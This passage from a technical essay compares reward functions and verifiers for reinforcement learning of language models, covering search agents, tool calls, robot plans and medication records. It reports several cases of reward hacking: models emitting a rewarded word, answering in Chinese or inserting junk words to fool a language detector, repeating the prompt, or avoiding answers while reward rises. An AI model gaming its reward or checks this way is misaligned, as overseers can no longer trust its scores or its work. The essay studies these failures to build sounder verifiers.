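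An extreme false negative rate did less harm. The verifier rejected every correct answer in English, which at first meant almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic after a delay.

The effect of a rewarded word or phrase depended on how often the model already used it and whether the accompanying behaviour led to correct answers. The team measured the second factor with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a phrase $t$:

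$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the phrase, and $A^*$ is the advantage that an error-free verifier would give. A positive value means that answers with the phrase are better than average. The team trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, rewarding any answer that contained the phrase. Four of them show the main patterns:

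| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

In two cases, the verifier rewarded a useless phrase that had a negative conditional advantage, meaning that it tended to appear in below-average answers. One phrase, "Reason step by", came from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The other, "Let me verify", was rare enough to disappear before the reward could reinforce it, and that model reached about the same accuracy as with an error-free verifier.

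Using an error-free verifier on one step in ten let models that would otherwise have plateaued improve after a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Do ordinary verifier errors cause the same damage?

The errors in the arithmetic experiment were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors in a real set of programming tests that always accepts certain wrong programs. Five training runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used a larger set with about 105 per problem. The runs were otherwise identical, and all used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

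The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. About 48% of the rewarded answers that failed a larger set of tests were wrong, while the rest failed because of problems such as faulty tests. Yet on new problems, models trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the original tests, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. The share of falsely accepted programs didn't grow over 400 training steps.

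The wrong programs had little in common. In the largest category, all 55 were different, and untrained models made the same mistakes. A word such as "python" can earn a reward on every question, but a bug that gets past three tests on one problem usually doesn't help on the next. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn an exploit.

Gupta and Joshi draw a similar distinction in their review. They conclude that the damage depends more on whether a model can find and reproduce an error than on how often the error occurs. They point out that random errors have a theory, but there is no comparable theory yet for errors that a model can exploit.

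A wrong drug name that earns a model partial credit on one record is of little use on the next, but if a checker ignores all argument values, the model can exploit it on every tool call. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, deliberately built faulty checkers for JSON tool calls and tested them on 500 incorrect calls to simple scheduling, email and search tools. A checker that looked only for the required keys accepted 437 of them. Adding a check of the tool's name reduced this to 374, and also checking the argument values reduced it to 187. The checker rejected all 500 only after it also banned extra keys, duplicate keys and text outside the JSON object.

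These counts fall in steps of about 62, roughly an eighth of the total, so they mostly reflect how many of the eight kinds of planted error each version could detect. They provide little evidence of how often real models make such errors. The test also contained no correct tool calls, so it can't show whether the strict checker would reject valid ones.

Ray then ran two simple search programs that tried answer templates and favoured those with high rewards. Both kept earning high rewards for mostly wrong answers with the faulty checkers, whereas reward and correctness rose and fell together with the strict ones. In a separate test, random search found a wrong but rewarded tool call within two attempts in 98 of 100 trials. None of these experiments trained a language model, so they show that such errors are easy to find but not how quickly a model would learn them.

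### How partial credit can help early and trap later

If a model gets a record completely right 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct record. An all-or-nothing reward gives no signal from those groups, while partial credit can still give a higher reward to a record with four correct values than to one with two.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how the same partial credit can hold a model back later. In their simplified theory, the pressure to make an answer $y$ more likely is

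$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. A common answer with a moderate reward can therefore grow much faster than a rare answer with a high one.

Suppose a model writes the correct warfarin record 1% of the time, a record with only the dose wrong 60% of the time, and worthless records the rest of the time. Leaf-by-leaf scoring gives these records 1, 0.83 and 0, for an average of 0.51. The training pressure towards a record is its probability times the difference between its score and the average. That is 0.01 × 0.49, or about 0.005, for the correct record and 0.60 × 0.32, or about 0.19, for the one with the wrong dose, which is nearly 40 times as strong. With an all-or-nothing reward, the pressure is about +0.010 for the correct record and −0.006 for the one with the wrong dose.

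Under partial credit, the model first learns to output the record with the wrong dose. Soon almost every answer in a group is that record, so the advantages shrink towards zero. The correct record still has the highest reward, so the model may eventually learn to output it, but Shang and colleagues proved that the extra delay can be arbitrarily long if the correct answer is rare enough at the start. Giving a half-right answer no credit is technically an error in the reward, but here it speeds up learning.

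They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was initially much easier for the model, it could learn only that one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally difficult, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

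The trap may be weaker for records than the calculation suggests. The proof treats answers as unrelated, but a record with one wrong dose shares five of its six values with the correct record. Learning to write one should therefore help the model write the other, and the theory also allows for this when answers are similar.

Developers of search agents face the same choice between exact match and token F1. Before training, a developer can sample several answers to each prompt and count how many are fully correct. If most prompts have at least one fully correct answer, an all-or-nothing reward already provides enough signal for training. If almost none do, partial credit may be the only usable signal at first, and the developer can switch to a stricter reward once fully correct answers become more common.

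## When has training on a similarity score worked?

Several teams have trained better models with a similarity reward than with an all-or-nothing one. Most of the direct comparisons involve search agents, which are language models that look up documents and then give a short answer. Token F1 worked better than exact match as a reward in two of these comparisons. In a third, it did worse until the team added small penalties.

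### Token F1 or exact match for search agents?

In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They first rewarded the model for searching and for using the right format, then rewarded it for its answer and subtracted 2 points for badly formatted output. They tried three answer rewards: exact match, token F1 and cover exact match, which accepts any answer that contains the reference. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the reference on three test sets.

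| Answer reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Cover exact match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Token F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The team reports that F1 improved the average by up to 52.6% in relative terms, from 39.7 to 60.6. Nearly all of this 20.9-point gain came from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, while the gain on HotpotQA was 3.4 points.

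Partial credit can't explain most of the improvement. Like exact match, cover exact match gives no partial credit, but it is more lenient, and it finished only 1.1 points behind F1. But the model trained on it often wrote long answers that included irrelevant information around the right one.

The exact-match run may also have gone wrong in an unusual way on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It got 29.0% of answers exactly right with an average F1 of 30.0, so its wrong answers shared almost no words with the references. The F1-trained model got 55.4% exactly right with an average F1 of 63.7, so its wrong answers overlapped with the references far more. The exact-match model would get scores like these if it often gave no answer, but Song and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

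The rewards also had different scales. The exact-match reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, while the F1 reward ranged from 0 to 1. The format penalty was 2 in both runs, so correctness counted half as much relative to format in the F1 run. I take the experiment as evidence that F1 suited this set-up, but not as a measure of how much partial credit helps.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, also chose F1 over exact match. In preliminary experiments, which they describe without numbers, the model wrote very long answers, which raised the chance of including the right one. Exact match should not encourage this, since it gives a long answer zero even if it contains the reference, so the reward may have been closer to cover exact match. F1 does discourage such answers. If the reference has two words and the model lists five different two-word names, including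 the right one, F1 gives it 4/12, or 0.33, while cover exact match gives it 1.

### The model that stopped answering

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*. They trained models with three and seven billion parameters using proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is older than GRPO and uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. The table shows average scores on seven sets of test questions, as percentages.

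| Reward | Exact match, 7B | Token F1, 7B | Exact match, 3B | Token F1, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

The larger model did worse with the F1 reward even when the team measured it by F1. Its score sometimes dropped sharply during training because the model stopped giving final answers. The accuracy of the answers it did give stayed fairly stable.

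The team repaired this by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the model never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer:

$$r = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With these penalties, training stayed stable, and F1 finished 0.7 points ahead of exact match on the larger model and 2.4 points ahead on the smaller one.

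Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to giving missing and wrong answers the same reward of zero, which let the model avoid hard reasoning without being penalized. That explains why the penalties helped, but not why training on F1 collapsed when training on exact match didn't. Exact match also gives zero to both, whereas F1 gives many wrong answers partial credit, which should have encouraged the model to answer. The experiment also lacks an exact-match run with the same penalties, so F1's final lead may come from the penalties instead of the F1 reward.

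### Nine runs with a small model

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, though with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on one dataset of hard questions and changed only the reward. They trained the model three times with each reward, using different random seeds for the order of the questions and the sampling of answers.

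The three rewards were exact match, token F1, and F1 with a floor, under which a well-formed answer earned 0.1 even if it shared no words with the reference. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over seven test sets with 51,713 questions in total, for the best version of each model within the first 180 training steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
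|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Token F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Token F1 with a floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |

The exact-match reward came last with all three seeds, even though the test measured exact matches. If the reward made no difference, the probability of this would be 1/27, or about 4%. The probability that any one of the three rewards would come last every time would be 1/9, or about 11%, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. The team also used the test questions to choose the best version of each model, which probably raised all the scores a little.

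Longer training made the ranking less clear. The runs with seed 44 continued to about step 310, where exact match reached 31.8%, compared with 30.9% for F1 with a floor and 35.2% for plain F1. The model might learn more slowly from exact match at this size.

A likely reason is the shortage of exact matches. Early in training, about 4.6% of the model's answers matched exactly, and GRPO compared only five answers per question. If every question were equally hard, the share of groups without an exact match would be

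$$(1-0.046)^5 \approx 0.79$$

The share is even higher when questions differ in difficulty, because the exact matches cluster on the easy ones. At least 79% of the groups therefore produced no update in the exact-match run, while F1 could still give different rewards to answers that shared different numbers of words with the reference. Jayadas and colleagues propose the same explanation but didn't record how much rewards varied within each group. They found that the exact-match runs had the smallest average updates with every seed.

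With 16 answers per question, the same calculation gives 47%, so a larger group might reduce exact match's disadvantage. This would take more computation, because the model has to write each extra answer and run the searches for it.

On the test questions that required several facts, the exact-match models also ran out of space or turns more often, in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with a floor. But among finished attempts with two searches, the exact-match models had the highest accuracy, at 38.6%. Much of the benefit of F1 seems to have come from learning to reach an answer. The finished attempts may have involved easier questions in one group than in another, so these figures don't reliably compare answer quality.

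### A higher reward without more right answers

The same experiment shows why a developer can't choose a reward by looking at training curves. For seed 44, the highest values reached during training were:

| Reward | Highest average reward | Highest exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 with a floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |
| Token F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |

F1 with a floor had by far the highest reward and the fewest exact matches. The floor gives 0.1 to well-formed answers that are entirely wrong, so a model can raise its reward just by fixing its format. The exact-match rates are almost the same, so I wouldn't rank the reward functions by them, but the reward values differ by up to two thirds.

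Before training had much effect, all the models had almost the same exact-match rate, but the three average rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. Plotting the three reward curves together would therefore make F1 with a floor look more than twice as good as exact match from the start.

### Why do the results conflict?

The studies differ in model size, training method, data and how they score missing answers. Of these differences, the scoring of missing answers fits the results best. In the table, "protected" means that a missing or badly formatted answer earned less than a well-formed wrong one.

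| Comparison | Model size | Training method | Was the F1 run protected? | Better reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7B | Reinforce++ | Yes | F1 |
| Xu and colleagues, F1 alone | 3B and 7B | PPO | No | Exact match |
| Xu and colleagues, with penalties | 3B and 7B | PPO | Yes | F1 |
| Jayadas and colleagues, F1 alone | 0.8B | GRPO | No | F1 |
| Jayadas and colleagues, with a floor | 0.8B | GRPO | Yes | F1 |

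F1 worked better than exact match as a training reward whenever the reward also protected against missing answers. Without that protection, F1 did better in one study but worse in the other. *R1-Searcher* applied a penalty of 2 to badly formatted outputs, including those with no answer, which may have prevented the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw.

Jayadas and colleagues' result doesn't fit this pattern. They trained with plain F1 and no protection, yet their model kept answering. They conclude that the conflict depends on whether the collapse occurs, and that nobody yet knows what triggers the collapse. Also, only *R1-Searcher* gave the exact-match run the same protection, so the other protected comparisons aren't fair to exact match.

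*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports both a success and a failure with F1 on a four-billion-parameter search agent. With a reward for matching answers, the agent stopped improving around step 2,000 and performed worse than a smaller published model. Verma then switched to F1, changed how GRPO scales its updates and discarded groups in which every answer earned the same reward. Performance improved somewhat, but Verma made the three changes together, so the improvement can't be credited to F1 alone.

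In a later test with F1 as the only reward, training collapsed and the agent made many needless searches. Verma stopped the run at about step 600. A version with extra terms for using the retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches lasted longer, but simply adding those terms to F1 let the reward rise to about 0.50 by step 1,000 while exact matches fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Verma's solution was to reduce the extra terms when the answer was poor. If $b$ is the sum of the extra terms, the reward became

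$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,b, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The extra terms have a weight of 0 when F1 is 0 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A wrong name that shares two of its three words with the reference has an F1 of 0.67 and still gets a weight of 0.44. The change makes it harder to earn reward by running many useless searches, but a wrong answer that nearly matches the reference can still get more than half of the available bonus.

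### Robot plans

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboGPT-R1*, used a similarity reward to train a model that plans household tasks for a simulated robot. The model has three billion parameters and works from images and written instructions. It first learned to imitate example plans and then trained with GRPO on this reward:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.8\,\frac{L}{n}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the longest common subsequence, counted in whole actions, and $n$ is the number of actions in the reference plan. The team compared this reward with two others, using the same model and training data. One counted actions that matched at the same position, and the other, from an earlier planner called REBP, gave credit for a correct beginning. The final test was whether the robot completed the task.

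| Accuracy reward | All tasks completed | Long tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None, before reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 26% |
| Actions at the same position | 43.7% | 20% |
| REBP reward | 48.3% | 34% |
| Longest common subsequence | 55.3% | 50% |

The LCS reward may have helped because an extra action near the start doesn't lower it. Suppose the reference is "find apple, pick up apple, find table, put down apple", and the model writes "open drawer" followed by all four correct actions. A reward for matching actions at the same position gives zero, as does a reward for the correct beginning. The LCS contains all four reference actions, so $L/n$ is 1. Such a shift has more chances to occur in a long plan, which could explain why the largest gain was on long tasks.

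Most of the improvement required a larger dataset of similar household tasks. When Liu and colleagues used the LCS reward with only the original training data, the completion rate rose from 42.0% to 44.3%. But the choice of reward also mattered, because training with the other two rewards in the table used the larger dataset too.

The test was fairly small. The published scores are consistent with 50 tasks in each of six categories. If so, the number of completed long tasks rose from 13 to 25, which is eight more than with the REBP reward, and chance could account for part of that lead. Some of the improvement carried over to a different simulated environment, where the trained model completed 22.0% of tasks, compared with 14.7% for the original model.

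The formula also doesn't penalize extra actions, because it divides by the reference length. This is why a second dose didn't lower the score of the medication plan, which was scored by the same formula. Liu and colleagues warn against rewards that a model can raise by writing more actions, but a model can still raise theirs that way. An unnecessary "open drawer" may do no harm in a kitchen, but for a medical procedure I would at least divide by the length of the longer plan.

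### Tool calls

*STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on JSON records. It trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write tool calls as JSON, first by having it imitate the output probabilities of an eight-billion-parameter model and then with GRPO.

Their reward compares arguments by name, so each value has to appear under the right key. For an output call $p$ and a reference call $g$, the similarity is

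$$\mathrm{sim}(p,g)=\frac{\sum_{k\in K_p\cap K_g}s(p_k,g_k)}{|K_p\cup K_g|}$$

$K_p$ and $K_g$ are the sets of argument names in the two calls. The function $s$ uses ROUGE-L for text but requires an exact match for numbers and true-or-false values. Missing and extra arguments enlarge the denominator, which lowers the score. Badly formatted outputs and calls to tools that aren't on the list get −1.

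The next table applies the formula to a call with three arguments from the warfarin record: `patient`, `drug` and `dose_mg`.

| Output | Verdict | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments in a different order | Right | 1.00 |
| Dose written as 2.50 | Right | 1.00 |
| Dose changed to 25 | Wrong | 0.67 |
| Warfarin changed to heparin | Wrong | 0.67 |
| Patient and drug swapped | Wrong | 0.33 |
| Ana Ruiz changed to Eva Ruiz | Wrong | 0.83 |

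This assumes that the program reads 2.50 as a number. The reward avoids most of the problems of whole-record token F1. Order has no effect, a misplaced value earns nothing, and a wrong dose loses a third of the score. The remaining weakness is text that identifies someone, because naming another patient with the same surname still earns half the credit for that argument.

Ni and colleagues trained the same starting model with each of four rewards and tested the resulting models on two sets of tool-calling tasks. One, a binary reward, gave credit only for a fully successful call. Two others, ToolRL and SWiRL, come from earlier work on tool use, and SWiRL uses a model to judge individual steps.

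| Reward | BFCLv3 | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 51.05 | 35.7 |
| ToolRL | 48.59 | 40.5 |
| SWiRL | 51.10 | 40.3 |
| Similarity | 51.70 | 53.0 |

On BFCLv3, training on similarity beat training on the binary reward by only 0.65 points, too little to support a strong conclusion from one run. On ACEBench, the difference was 17.3 points. ACEBench requires calls in a Python-like format, although the model had trained on JSON. Training on the binary reward lowered the model's ACEBench score from the 39.0 it had before reinforcement learning.

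The large gain probably doesn't depend on one favourable setting. When the team varied the settings of the imitation stage before training with the similarity reward, the ACEBench scores ranged from 47.8 to 53.0, all well above the binary reward's 35.7. But the published comparison uses the best of these settings, and the team didn't test the binary reward with the others.

The starting model also mattered. Training on the similarity reward raised the ACEBench score from 27.2 to 39.3 without the imitation stage, and the score reached 53.0 with it. A similarity reward seems to work better when the model already writes reasonable calls and needs to choose between them.

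### Code patches

In *SWE-RL* (2025), Wei and colleagues at Meta rewarded code patches for resembling the patches human programmers had written. A badly formatted patch earned −1. Any other patch earned a similarity score between 0 and 1, which the team calculated from the two texts with a standard Python library. The team could therefore train on past changes from many software projects without setting up each project and running its tests.

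In the final evaluation, which did run tests, the resulting 70-billion-parameter model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The system wrote many candidate patches and used tests to choose among them, so the training reward doesn't account for all of this result. The graded reward also worked better than one that gave credit only for patches identical to the reference, which a model rarely produces.

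Text similarity still doesn't show whether a patch works, just as BLEU scores didn't reliably separate working Codex programs from failing ones. Good results with this reward show that the similarity scores were useful for training on average, across a large and varied set of bugs.

### Instructions and free text

BLEU has worked surprisingly well on open-ended instructions. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether BLEU agreed with people's choices between two chatbot responses, using 889 prompts and reference answers written by stronger language models. The paper compared BLEU with reward models, which are neural networks that learn from human preferences to score a response without a reference.

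| Scoring method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Choosing the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8B | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27B | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper's first version gives one figure for the larger reward model in the introduction and the other in the results. With 889 prompts, the margin of error for BLEU's agreement is about three percentage points, so the gap between BLEU and the larger model is uncertain whichever figure is correct.

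BLEU's agreement with human preferences depended on the quality of the references. Agreement was above 72% with a single reference from a strong model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but fell to 60.9% with one from a very small model, which is worse than always choosing the longer response. Agreement also fell when the references were much longer than the responses.

BLEU did well on writing and code but poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues think this is because the same mathematical expression can be written in many ways. In most records, as in mathematics, a small change to a value can matter far more than a large change in wording.

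The team then trained three models on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, for which the models' initial responses had the lowest BLEU scores. They compared GRPO with BLEU as the reward, GRPO with the 8B reward model's score as the reward, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference answers. A separate language model judged the results. The table shows averages over four benchmarks.

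| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved every model. Qwen2.5-7B improved almost as much as it did with a reward model, but Qwen2.5-3B gained only about 60% as much. Llama-3.1-8B improved more with BLEU than with the reward model, though plain fine-tuning did better than both. Human evaluators rated the responses of BLEU-trained models about as highly as those of models trained with a reward model. Calculating BLEU was up to 48 times faster than running the 8B reward model.

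These results look very different from those of Paulus and colleagues, who trained summarisers on ROUGE and got text that ended in fragments. Chang and colleagues started with much stronger models, and many implementations of the GRPO formula they followed include a penalty for moving far from the starting model. BLEU also counts sequences of up to four words, so a broken sentence loses more than it would under a score that only counts single words. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

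A scorer that learns from examples may do even better. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* introduces PrefBERT, a model for scoring long free-form responses. Human evaluators preferred responses from models trained with PrefBERT to those from models trained with traditional similarity metrics. BLEU can still be a useful reward, even if it isn't the best one.

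Embedding similarity has also worked as part of a reward. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo and colleagues gave it a quarter of the total weight and used it to compare short diagnosis names, where a strict cut-off kept false positives rare.

### What the successful cases have in common

Most of the successful rewards compare small units. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, answers averaged between two and three tokens early in training, so one wrong word usually removed at least a third of the score. *RoboGPT-R1* compares whole actions, and *STAR* compares one argument at a time. A single mistake therefore changes the reward noticeably, whereas one wrong token in a 100-token record scored as one string would lower token F1 by only 0.01.

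In many of the tasks, partly correct outputs are also useful. A response to a writing request can be better or worse without being entirely right or wrong, and a robot plan with most of its actions in order is a good basis for improvement. But a medication order with the wrong dose is unsafe even if the rest of it is correct, so partial credit for it can be justified only as a temporary aid in training. The search-agent results suggest that this aid is most valuable when a model almost never gets an answer fully right.

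GRPO makes the absolute size of a score less important because it learns by comparing answers to the same question. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the better response had a BLEU score of 0.18 and the worse one had 0.10. Both scores are low, but they rank the responses correctly. This helps when a reference is only one of many good answers. GRPO isn't required, though, since *R1-Searcher* succeeded with Reinforce++, which doesn't compare answers to the same question in the same way.

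Several teams used a separate penalty for missing or malformed outputs. *R1-Searcher* and *STAR* imposed large format penalties, while Xu and colleagues needed a penalty of only 0.1 to stop their model from avoiding answers. A small penalty can be enough because, if a wrong answer and no answer would otherwise both earn zero, even a slight difference in reward favors answering. For JSON, the same approach would give an unparsable record a lower reward than a valid record with every value wrong.

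All of these teams measured success with something other than the training reward. Simulated robots had to finish their tasks, and code patches had to pass tests. Jayadas and colleagues counted exact matches both during training and on new questions, and found that the highest reward during training didn't come with the most exact matches. A developer who trains on partial credit for medication orders should also track how many complete orders are correct, and stop training or change the reward if that number falls while the average similarity rises.

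## What can replace a similarity score, and how should the replacement be tested?

A program can compare a record with its reference field by field, using a separate rule for each kind of value. This is stricter than a similarity score when a small difference matters, such as 2.5 versus 25 mg, and more lenient when a difference is harmless, such as the order of keys. When the output is a query, a tool call or a converted document, a program can instead check what the output does.

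### A field-by-field verifier

The verifier needs the output, the reference, a schema and a rule for each field. It works in six steps:

1. Parse the output as JSON, and reject it if parsing fails or a key appears twice in the same object.
2. Check the record against the schema, and reject it if a required key is missing, a type is wrong or an unknown key appears.
3. Flatten the record and the reference into pairs of a path and a value.
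4. Align the items of each list. If order matters, keep the position in the path. If it doesn't, replace the position with an identifying field, so that `orders[0].drug` becomes `orders[Ana Ruiz].drug`.
5. Compare the two values at each path by the rule for that field. Count a missing or extra path as a wrong field.
6. Combine the results into one score.

For the warfarin record, the rules could be:

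| Path | Rule | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `patient` | Same text, ignoring extra spaces | Ana Ruiz | Eva Ruiz |
| `drug` | Exact match with a listed name of the drug | warfarin, Coumadin | heparin |
| `dose_mg` | Same number, with no tolerance | 2.5, 2.50 | 25, 5.2 |
| Each step | Exact match with a listed wording of that step | give dose, administer dose | skip dose, give no dose |

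NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing verifiers, recommends using the narrowest rule that still covers every valid answer and ignoring only the differences declared irrelevant in the task.

Ignoring punctuation suits comparisons of names but can be dangerous for numbers. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks with structured outputs. Comparing the raw text flagged 13 real failures but also produced 10 false alarms, such as "TechCorp Inc" marked wrong because the reference was "TechCorp Inc." Ignoring case, spaces and punctuation removed the false alarms. But applying the same rule to a dose stored as text would make 2.5 match 25 again.

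Chavan's tests also show why a verifier must check more than the schema. Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema, raised all five models to 100% schema validity. The smallest model still made only one of two required tool calls, which the schema allowed because its minimum was one. Another model wrote an email whose whole body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." and got full marks, because the scoring program checked only whether each parameter was present.

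### How should the program combine the fields?

Suppose a record has $n$ fields and the output gets $k$ of them right. The program can give credit only for a perfect record, give the share of correct fields, or give partial credit that stays below a cap $c$:

$$r_{\text{all}}=\begin{cases}1 & k=n\\ 0 & k<n\end{cases}\qquad r_{\text{share}}=\frac{k}{n}\qquad r_{\text{cap}}=\begin{cases}1 & k=n\\ c\,\dfrac{k}{n} & k<n\end{cases}$$

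The table applies these formulas to variants of the warfarin record, with a cap of 0.5.

| Output | Verdict | Fields right | All or nothing | Share | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma missing | Wrong | Doesn't parse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient field missing | Wrong | Fails the schema | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient and drug swapped | Wrong | 4 of 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| First two steps reversed | Wrong | 4 of 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
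| Warfarin changed to heparin | Wrong | 5 of 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Dose changed to 25 | Wrong | 5 of 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| "skip dose" | Wrong | 5 of 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Keys in reverse order | Right | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dose written as 2.50 | Right | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps reworded, all wordings listed | Right | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps reworded, two wordings not listed | Right | 4 of 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

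The last row is a false negative. It is also an inversion under both kinds of partial credit, because the heparin record scores higher. The verifier's accuracy is limited by the quality of its lists.

One wrong field keeps the capped score below 0.5 however long the record is, whereas the plain share climbs towards 1. The cap also changes what GRPO reinforces. In the earlier group of one correct record, two with the wrong drug and one with every value wrong, the advantages are:

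| Output | ROUGE-L | Share | Capped at 0.5 | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.74 | +0.85 | +1.52 | +1.73 |
| Wrong drug (two records) | +0.49 | +0.43 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
| Every value wrong | −1.72 | −1.71 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

With the plain share, the update makes the wrong-drug records more likely, almost as much as ROUGE-L does, while the cap makes them slightly less likely. The cap has no effect in a group without a fully correct record, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, so partial credit still helps the model early in training.

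A cap weakens the trap that partial credit can create but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, the training pressure towards a common record with the wrong dose was nearly 40 times the pressure towards the rare correct one. A cap of 0.5 reduces this ratio to about 13, and a cap of 0.2 reduces it to about four.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DocPO*, use a reward of this kind to train a model that converts printed formulas into LaTeX. A formula that doesn't compile earns nothing. Any other formula earns

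$$r = 0.8\,m + 0.2\,e$$

where $m$ is 1 if a language model judges the meaning to be right and 0 otherwise, and $e$ is the edit-distance similarity to the reference. A formula with the wrong meaning earns at most 0.2, and one with the right meaning at least 0.8. Edit distance alone would penalise `a \over b` when the reference is `\frac{a}{b}`, although both print the same fraction. The table gives the formula scores after training, on a standard test and on a harder one that the team built.

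| Reward | Standard test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| None, before reinforcement learning | 92.61 | 86.69 |
| Edit distance only | 92.86 | 85.89 |
| Meaning and edit distance, no compile check | 92.93 | 86.61 |
| Meaning and edit distance, with compile check | 93.93 | 87.69 |
| The same, sharpened during training | 94.70 | 92.88 |

Training on edit distance alone slightly lowered the score on hard formulas. The largest gain on them came from sharpening, which raises the reward to a power that grows from 1 towards 9 during training. Like any rescaling, sharpening can't repair an inversion, but it widens the gap between a perfect answer and a nearly perfect one. In the group above, raising ROUGE-L to the ninth power would cut the advantage of the wrong-drug records from +0.49 to +0.02.

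### Checking what an output does

Two database queries can look different and return the same rows. A program that runs both and compares the results, as the SPARQL reward does, accepts either form. But a wrong query can return the right rows by chance. Suppose the ward's database lists only Ana Ruiz, on 2.5 mg of warfarin, and Ben Cole, on 500 mg of metformin. If the request is for everyone on warfarin, a query for everyone with a dose of 2.5 still returns the right answer, Ana Ruiz. Adding a third patient, on 5 mg of warfarin, would expose the mistake because the query would miss that patient. It therefore helps to run each query on several databases with different contents.

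Tool calls often change a database, and a program can compare its final state with the state that the reference calls produce. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, trained models in 85 simulated services, such as shops and travel agencies, and concluded that neither the final state nor the sequence of calls is enough to decide correctness. A lookup leaves the database unchanged whether the agent reads the right order, the wrong one or none at all. Comparing calls with a reference has the opposite weakness, because it can penalise an agent for making independent lookups in a different order. The team marked the arguments that don't affect correctness so that the comparison could skip them, and combined both checks:

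$$R=\alpha R_{\text{calls}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{state}}-\gamma P_{\text{length}}$$
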